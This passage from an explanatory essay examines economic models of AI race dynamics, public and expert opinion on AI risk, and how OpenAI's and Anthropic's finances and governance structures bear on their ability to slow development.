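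Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since anyone could then veto a road or a power station. Societies usually let some people impose risks on others when the risks are small, the people who bear them share in the benefits and a public authority sets the limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most an industry should normally impose on the public. A 5 per cent risk spread over ten years would be 50 times that limit.

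People also differ in what they stand to gain. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones also expects poorer people to accept more risk. In the tenfold bet with risk aversion of 2, an average American would accept a 13 per cent risk. Someone with half the average consumption would accept 26 per cent, and someone with five times the average would accept less than 3 per cent.

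The calculation assumes the same tenfold gain for everyone, but so far people in richer countries use AI far more. If poor people gain nothing, their break-even risk is zero, so the result is weak grounds for calling speed a policy for the poor that the rich are blocking. The model also gives implausible results at low incomes. With these numbers, a year of life would be worth nothing to anyone consuming less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less and plainly value their lives, so the formula is not a valid way to decide what risks they would accept.

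Most Americans polled have said they prefer caution. In a representative Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. In that survey, 64 per cent wanted either no superhuman AI until developers could show that it was safe or none at all, while 5 per cent supported fast development with little regulation.

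An advocacy group chose the questions in the second poll, which may have affected the result, but Gallup found a similarly large majority. Neither poll's headline question gave people odds of extinction to weigh against earlier cures, and people in one rich country can't speak for the world. The polls still rule out any claim that the American public has tacitly agreed to development at full speed.

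The best reply is that delay also harms people without their consent. Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, and the people whom earlier AI could have saved have not agreed to wait for more safety research. A government that orders a pause makes a choice on their behalf, just as a company does when it scales AI. Lack of consent therefore can't decide the question by itself, and a delay that doesn't improve safety only leads to more deaths.

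Delay, however, leaves the decision open. People can end a pause they regret, but they can't reverse an extinction. This doesn't help patients who die in the meantime, but the treatments they need don't have to come from a superintelligence. During a pause, governments can speed up clinical trials and companies can apply existing models to medicine. Bostrom notes that if better medicine sharply reduced deaths before superintelligence arrived, a longer wait could be worthwhile. Where the interests of dying patients still conflict with everyone else's safety, a company that earns more by launching sooner is a poor judge between them.

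## How does competition push companies to go faster than they would choose?

A company that thinks its next model is too dangerous to launch may launch it anyway if it expects a rival to get there first. Race dynamics are incentives like this, which make each competitor go faster or take less care than it would without rivals. Economists study them with game theory, working out what each player would do given the others' choices. They look for an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice, even if they all dislike the result.

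### How a lead pays for safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early mathematical model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

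A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead in capability by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

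s(1 − e) ≥ s − d

which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower, so it chooses d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader tried to be completely safe, the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.8, which it would prefer to the payoff of 0.5 it gets if the leader succeeds. With enmity of 0.2, the same lead is enough for the leader to be completely safe.

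In the model, enmity includes everything a team loses by coming second. A company that cared only about humanity would have no enmity towards a rival whose AI would serve people equally well, so it would have no reason to cut corners. OpenAI's Charter came close to promising this attitude when it offered to assist a safety-conscious project that was about to succeed. But a company that needs to win to repay its investors has high enmity, even if its founders are friendly towards their rivals.

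The formula seems to support the argument that a careful company or country should stay well ahead. But it takes each team's capability as given, so it leaves out the race to get the lead. It also assumes that the leader uses as much of its lead for safety as it can without falling behind.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the risk depends on the number of teams and what the teams know. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1.

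| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding more teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability, so the leader has less room to slow down for safety without being overtaken.

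The more surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut precautions. The race is always safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 resembled this case, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which methods would work.

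Both results have exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. If enmity between teams is low and cutting corners helps a lot, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

Each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, but real companies can slow down to see whether a rival will do the same, or speed up to punish a rival that breaks a promise.

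### When both companies would rather slow down

In September 2026, days after Amodei called for companies to pace the frontier, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). It models two firms that care only about profit and that watch and respond to each other, and examines when they would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of all its past progress. A safety threshold marks how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Disaster is impossible while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which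 disasters arrive, so 5 per cent a year means roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year.

A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at a rate of α − β, where α is the gain from its own progress and β is the smaller loss from its rival's. If both pace themselves, advancing at the same rate g as the safety threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk.

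The comparison is simplest if the hazard is a constant, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. Starting level with each other and with the threshold, each firm's value as a multiple of its current yearly profit is

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ, the yearly risk from racing, is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing. Suppose safety advances half as fast as firms can, and profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race. Pacing reduces that growth to 5 per cent, so both firms are better off pacing if the risk is above 5 per cent a year.

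At a lower hazard of 4 per cent a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about one in three. Two profit-maximising firms would still choose racing over pacing, even if they could sign a binding agreement to slow down, so competition is not what makes them go fast. They accept the risk because they count only their own lost profits.

In the model, profits grow without limit as capability increases, which favours racing. A firm whose market had a maximum size would gain less from reaching that maximum sooner, so it would probably accept less risk.

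### Why they may race anyway

A hazard above 5 per cent makes both firms prefer pacing, but it doesn't guarantee that they will pace. Fudenberg and Koh find a second cutoff, at (1 − g)α, up to which racing remains an equilibrium. If α is 30 per cent and β is 20 per cent, this second cutoff is 15 per cent a year. There are then three possibilities:

- Below 5 per cent, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
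- Between 5 and 15 per cent, both are equilibria.
- Above 15 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

Between the two cutoffs, competition can push firms to go faster than they would choose. At a hazard of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 15 per cent, each firm is worth 10 times its current yearly profit if both pace, but only 6.7 times if both race. Racing also exposes them to a 63 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. But a firm that is sure its rival will always race does worse by slowing down, because it gives up growth and gets only a brief period of safety, which ends when the rival passes the threshold.

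Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that has a small lead and is exactly at the threshold. If it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the firm's value is about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced from the start. If the rival also slows down on catching up, the firm's value is about 7 per cent higher. Whether slowing down raises the firm's value therefore depends on what its rival does, so the firm's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

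Two firms can use a threat to sustain the better equilibrium, in which both go slower. Each firm keeps to the slower pace as long as both always have, but if either speeds up, both race forever. The prospect of a dangerous race discourages each firm from starting one.

Cooperation is harder when it starts late. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the firms would have to stop growing for a long time, and remain in danger, while safety caught up. If the gap is large enough, they prefer to keep racing. A company that plans to race now and slow down once the danger is obvious may find that neither it nor its rival wants to stop by then.

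Faster safety research makes AI safer, and it also means firms lose less by slowing down, because those that follow the threshold can grow faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two cutoffs fall from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6 per cent. But safety research may not be enough to prevent a race. If the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

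### Hidden models make cheating easier

In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can see how capable the other's AI is. Real companies often keep their best systems to themselves for months, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system and deploying it. Rivals notice a new capability only when the delay ends, which is also when the profits and danger begin.

A firm that has promised to pace can now race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival notices and responds. A longer delay makes this lead larger and cheating more tempting. With the same figures as before, firms can keep pacing despite a delay of almost six years at a hazard of 10 per cent, about one year at 6 per cent and six months at 5.5 per cent. On these numbers, a few months of secrecy would prevent pacing only when firms barely prefer it to racing. If profits, risk and discounting all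 ran ten times faster, the tolerable delays would be ten times shorter.

Pacing holds above the upper cutoff however long the delay, and fails below the lower cutoff even with no delay. Secrecy matters between the two cutoffs, where firms need some assurance about each other. Firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, because a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms that see each other clearly can each hold back as long as the other does. Transparency between companies is therefore most useful if they can respond to what they learn by slowing down together.

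### Where a sincere mission enters

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore the harm a disaster does to anyone else. The economists add in a footnote that if firms counted society's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer circumstances in which firms always race.

The effect could be very large. If the hazard is only 1 per cent a year and the other figures stay the same, racing is worth 16.7 times current yearly profit to each firm and pacing is worth 10 times, so a firm that counts only profit strongly prefers to race. If the firm also counts a social loss of K years' profit in the event of a disaster, the present value of the expected loss from racing is K × 0.01/(0.15 + 0.01), or K/16. The firm then prefers pacing once K exceeds about 107.

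For a firm that earns $10 billion a year, this is a loss of $1.1 trillion. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, so 40 remaining years are worth $10 million, and the firm's loss equals about 107,000 deaths. A disaster that killed everyone would be tens of thousands of times worse. A company that gave even a small weight to those deaths would want to slow down at far lower risks than its investors would.

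But one company's sincerity isn't enough. If its rival cares only about profit and the hazard is 1 per cent, the rival will race whatever the sincere company does. The danger depends on the most capable AI, so slowing down alone can leave the world almost as unsafe as before. To reduce the risk, the sincere company has to persuade its rival to slow down too, or find someone who can constrain both.

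### Can a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), the threat of disaster does nothing to restrain a race, however bad the disaster would be.

Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the winner takes the whole prize, V. Deploying costs I. The AGI is safe with probability p, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each player D. A player that deploys gets

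pV − (1 − p)D − I

and a player that lets its rival deploy gets

−(1 − p)D

The disaster term is the same in both cases, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying is better whenever pV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose the AGI is worth 4, costs 1 to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would reduce each player's payoff by 20. Deploying first gives an expected payoff of −1.8, while coming second gives −4, so each player prefers to deploy even though both would get 0 if nobody did. A player with no rival would expect to gain from deploying only if the AGI were worth more than 6.25, but in a race players deploy if it is worth more than 1.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster rises from 20 to 100, the top of the region rises to 26.25 and the bottom stays at 1.25, so a worse disaster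 widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

In both models, disaster harms both players, but the risk of it often deters Fudenberg and Koh's firms and fails to deter Tan's players. The models differ in what happens when one player holds back. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that both wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger at once, and its rival, which also fears disaster, may slow down too.

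Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this explanation. A country that refrains from a first strike usually survives, so a worse war gives it a stronger reason to refrain. Tan also assumes that AGI becomes safer with more research time, but his calculation leaves out this benefit of waiting because it compares going first and second at the same moment. The separate assumption that the winner takes the whole prize makes going first attractive. If the loser got half the prize, neither player would accept the downside of deploying first.

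Tan argues that a race is already under way, so a player has to assume that its rival will keep accelerating. That assumption is reasonable if the rival is about to deploy and won't negotiate, but less so if it is months behind or has offered to slow down. Tan accepts that a leader can put safety first if reliable monitoring shows that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. He also warns that monitoring could backfire near the end of the race, because a player that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

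Caring about catastrophe can make a race worse. Tan considers a player that believes its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts the chances at 80 and 70 per cent, going first reduces the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points by its own estimate. If a disaster costs 20 and deploying costs 1, that reduction is worth 2. The player would therefore deploy even if the AGI earned it nothing, and the more it cared about the disaster, the stronger its reason to deploy would be.

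Tan calls this the saviour's trap and sees the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk, though Amodei denies that this is Anthropic's strategy. A company with a sincere mission therefore slows down if it expects its rivals to respond to restraint, but it can speed up if it expects them to race and trusts them less than itself.

### An AI race between strangers

Both economic models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment on how people play such a game. The experiment recruited 471 participants, and the analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

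Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company. In every round, they chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. Unsafe choices increased the winner's risk of a setback that wiped out all their points. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

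The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found practically no difference. People's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The 10 per cent group, added later, differed modestly from the others. The regression results suggest that its members took more risks, although one chart's caption says the opposite.

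The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players choose safe development for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. If one player makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the most dangerous group, one unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10 per cent risk, so the player can expect about 99 points. But if both always choose unsafe development in that group, each can expect only about 7. Because a tiny lead wins the whole prize, a few unsafe choices can greatly raise a player's expected score, provided that the other player does not do the same.

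The opponent's last move predicted people's choices better. For participants who had just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80 per cent. This fits the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads as each side responds to the other. In the analysis planned in advance, however, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

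The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so people who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without accounting for people's first moves. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate was that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

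The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group that faced the same risks without a rival. And the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger their opponent or the public.

### How worried are the experts?

Experts on AI risk take race dynamics seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 of them between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It covered 24 risks, including competitive dynamics, in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems to gain an advantage.

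The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks as the highest-rated risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would lead to catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and a 7 per cent chance if both made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks.

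This was one of the largest falls for any risk. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell by about as many percentage points, from 21.5 and 21 per cent respectively to 12 per cent each, but by a smaller proportion. The experts may think race pressure is easier to reduce than those dangers, which would fit the idea that companies could escape a race by coordinating. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into such differences. The survey did not specify the efforts, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

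The survey's definition of "catastrophic" was also much broader than extinction, and included more than a million deaths or financial losses of over $100 billion. Many of the experts had volunteered, and each rated only risks they claimed to know about, so they may worry more than other specialists do. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do.

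The experts held developers of general-purpose AI and governments mainly responsible for dealing with most of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition weakens both. A developer that takes precautions bears the cost while society gets most of the benefit, so developers have a reason to press governments for weaker rules. If developers succeed, neither companies nor governments will slow the race.

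### From models to real companies

Nobody has measured the quantities that decide whether firms in these models hold back or race. Estimates of AI risk differ widely, and companies' forecasts of what they would earn by going faster are private. In the example, raising the hazard from 4 to 6 per cent turns a race that both firms want into one that both might prefer to avoid. The models can therefore show how competition could trap firms in a race they would rather avoid, but not whether OpenAI and Anthropic are in that position.

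Real companies also can't see a safety threshold, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms always know where it is and agree about it. Two companies can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe, so each may sincerely believe that it is pacing while the other is racing. The companies also do much of the safety research themselves, so the speed of safety progress depends partly on their decisions.

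Companies don't act as one person either, since researchers can resign, directors can overrule a chief executive, and investors can demand growth. There are also more than two competitors, and some are in countries with different laws. A company has to face customers or a court after a disaster, unlike an anonymous participant playing for points. These pressures could make real companies more or less careful than the players, and neither the models nor the experiment shows which.

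A company's claim that competition forces it to go fast can be checked. If the claim is true, the company would rather that everyone slowed down. It should welcome ways to verify what its rivals are doing, let them verify its own progress, and slow down if they slow down. If it keeps racing after its rivals have credibly offered to slow down, competition no longer explains its speed. The evidence has to come from the companies' actual delays and releases.

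## Can a company's structure protect its mission from its investors?

A company can slow down only if it can still pay its bills and the people who want to slow down control it. Anthropic described its bills and who controls it in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public.

### What Anthropic owes for compute

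Published totals for Anthropic's compute contracts range from $417 billion to over $900 billion, mainly because they include different kinds of commitment. The lowest, in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, covers only what Anthropic must pay to rent chips and servers whatever happens to its business. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* cites Fortune's total, which adds $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031.

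Anthropic's deals with six partners total $518 billion, according to a September draft of the prospectus seen by Reuters and reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chip company Broadcom account for about $414 billion, or 80 per cent, and Anthropic has to pay nearly all of this whether or not it uses the compute. Most of the rest is for deals with Musk's xAI, which Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice.

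In October, MarketWatch put Anthropic's computing commitments at $807 billion, a total that combined firm contracts with possible spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic had blacked out its own total in that version of the filing. An amended version of 2 November put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mint reported a similar total of $900.9 billion, plus another $150 billion to $175 billion in deals without fixed amounts.

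Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that pace, the $895.4 billion in payments equals about 13 years of revenue, though revenue is growing and some payments aren't due until the 2040s. Of the total, $69.8 billion, or about a year's revenue, is due within 12 months. About half is due by the end of 2030, an average of over $100 billion a year.

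### Could Anthropic afford a pause?

Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes one that runs until April 2036. If Anthropic spends less than $110 billion with Amazon by then, it has to pay the difference. A company with such contracts saves little by switching off its training runs.

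Anthropic could still afford a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its IPO and a private share sale in November brought in roughly another $105 billion. If its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year during a pause while its compute payments rose to $105 billion, it would be short by $37 billion a year, before paying staff and the cloud companies that resell Claude. Its cash would cover that gap for several years, or for about three years if revenue halved and the gap grew to $71 billion.

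Anthropic could also sell some of the compute it no longer needed for training. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and customers wanted more than it could supply.

The greater danger is that customers would leave. Models less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, Yeni Şafak reports. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts and can stop buying at any time. A slower build-out would also delay some of Anthropic's funding, because Amazon is releasing up to $15 billion in loans and other financing only as the company reaches targets for computing capacity.

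A pause of a few months would be expensive, but Anthropic could afford it. A pause of several years could ruin the company, especially if its rivals carried on. Each new contract makes a long pause harder, though none requires Anthropic to train a more dangerous model next month.

### OpenAI's board against its investors

OpenAI's capped-profit company gave investors no control. The non-profit's directors had a duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive, even if this cost investors money. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

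Altman was back at OpenAI within five days of his removal. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes this to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

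The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's money and compute. Any board that wants to stop a frontier company faces the same problem, whatever its rules on appointments.

The episode is weaker evidence that profit defeated safety. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The old board also gave staff almost no explanation for the dismissal, and directors who could point to a dangerous test result might get more support.

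### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its non-profit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object, because they are responsible for protecting charitable assets in their states. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring that October.

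The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors had the rest. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors.

OpenAI also abolished the cap on profits. Under the old rules, the non-profit would have received nearly all the profits if AGI had made OpenAI extremely rich. The non-profit now gets the return on its shares, plus a right to additional shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI's own forecasts about AGI are right, this was a very large transfer from a charity to investors.

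In return for not opposing the deal, the attorneys general obtained several conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to be independent of the company's board.
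- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

The condition on safety questions goes further than the law on public benefit corporations, which would let directors weigh safety against profit. But apart from Kolter, the same people initially sat on both boards. If the company's directors made a reckless decision, those people would have to overrule themselves. The Foundation also has a reason to want OpenAI's shares to rise, since most of its wealth is in them.

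### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to run it as a charity. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding.

OpenAI kept its new structure, but the verdict was about timing and did not settle whether its leaders had broken a promise to the public. Musk was a poor representative of the public because his AI company competed with OpenAI and would have gained if he had won. The case leaves the attorneys general as the main outside enforcers of OpenAI's charitable purpose. They can act for people who never gave OpenAI any money, but they are elected officials with many other duties, and one OpenAI case could take up much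 of their staff's time.

### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

No charity controls Anthropic, so its legal duty to the public comes from Delaware's law on public benefit corporations. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

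The duty lets directors put the public first when doing so costs money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public's interest.

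The law rarely forces them to do so. A balancing decision is lawful if the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it can choose its own measures and doesn't need an outside audit. Unless the charter sets a higher bar, the board and a simple majority of the voting shares can abandon the public benefit.

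Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. This law gives no right to sue to people who lose their jobs to AI, people who live beside data centres, or future generations. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

Anthropic's listing therefore made the company much easier to sue. At its IPO price of $83 a share, 2 per cent of the company would have cost over $20 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A campaign group could raise $2 million and ask a court to rule that Anthropic had neglected safety. The group would probably lose, because the law gives directors so much freedom, but the suit might force the company to reveal how it made the disputed decision.

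### Who controls Anthropic?

In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give its purpose more protection than the law does. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who would gradually gain the power to choose most of its directors. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, is now a trustee.

The trust was slow to use its powers at first. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 online post, objected that the trust had not replaced two trustees who had left or filled a vacant seat on the company's board.

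In autumn 2026, before the listing, Anthropic's seven founders gave themselves joint ownership of a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can outvote all the public shareholders. Mint reports that a founder can sell or give away 98 per cent of their own shares and keep that vote. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of remaining founders falls below three.

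Anthropic's board has seven seats. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* sets out who fills them:

| Seats | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1 per cent of the votes |
| 1 | The trust, with the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, but it needs consent to appoint or remove one of those four. It can dismiss Amodei only through the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes.

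Suppose the trust decided that Amodei was moving too fast and the founders backed him. If the seventh director agreed with the trust, its side could dismiss him by four votes to three. If that director sided with the founders, the trust would lose, and it couldn't replace the director without the committee's consent. If the seat were empty, the vote would tie at three to three and Amodei would keep his job. So the founders would win unless a director they had accepted voted against them.

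Zvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get votes on certain special matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's structure, thinks the new arrangements "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally change how the company is governed, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). That seems right for routine decisions, but the changes matter most in a serious dispute between the trust and the founders, when the trust would be most useful.

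The trust should become stronger once the founders have left. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that directors will then serve overlapping three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. But Zvi expects the most important decisions about AI to come before then, and he thinks the trust is more useful for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

### What Anthropic promises investors

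In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that its structure may lead to decisions against its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", a phrase quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its purpose. Investors who received these warnings would find it hard to claim that Anthropic had misled them if it later held back a model. But the warnings don't oblige Anthropic to give up profit.

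Anthropic is more cautious about slowing down in its prospectus than Amodei is in his speeches. Zvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also tells investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised more broadly that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes no condition about rivals. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would hold back a particular model that looked unsafe but wouldn't slow its general pace alone. But the speech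 gives no one outside the company a way to enforce the promise.

Anthropic also limits its call for pacing to certain models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report in Dagens PS, says the company explained that it wanted to pace future models capable of fully automating AI research, not current ones.

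But Anthropic's business depends on building those future models. According to Zvi, its core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that flaws in one model could pass to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also admits new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. Investors have therefore funded the development that Anthropic thinks the industry should slow down.

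Investors don't seem to expect the mission to cost them much. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to the public might lead some investors to value its shares less. In November, the shares sold for $83, above the expected range, and opened at $111.50. Before the listing, investment managers repeatedly called Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, but few of their questions were about its governance, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished. Underwood believes the company will choose safety over money. Investors may accept that risk because they expect enormous profits, or they may doubt that Anthropic will make that choice.

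### Google and Meta

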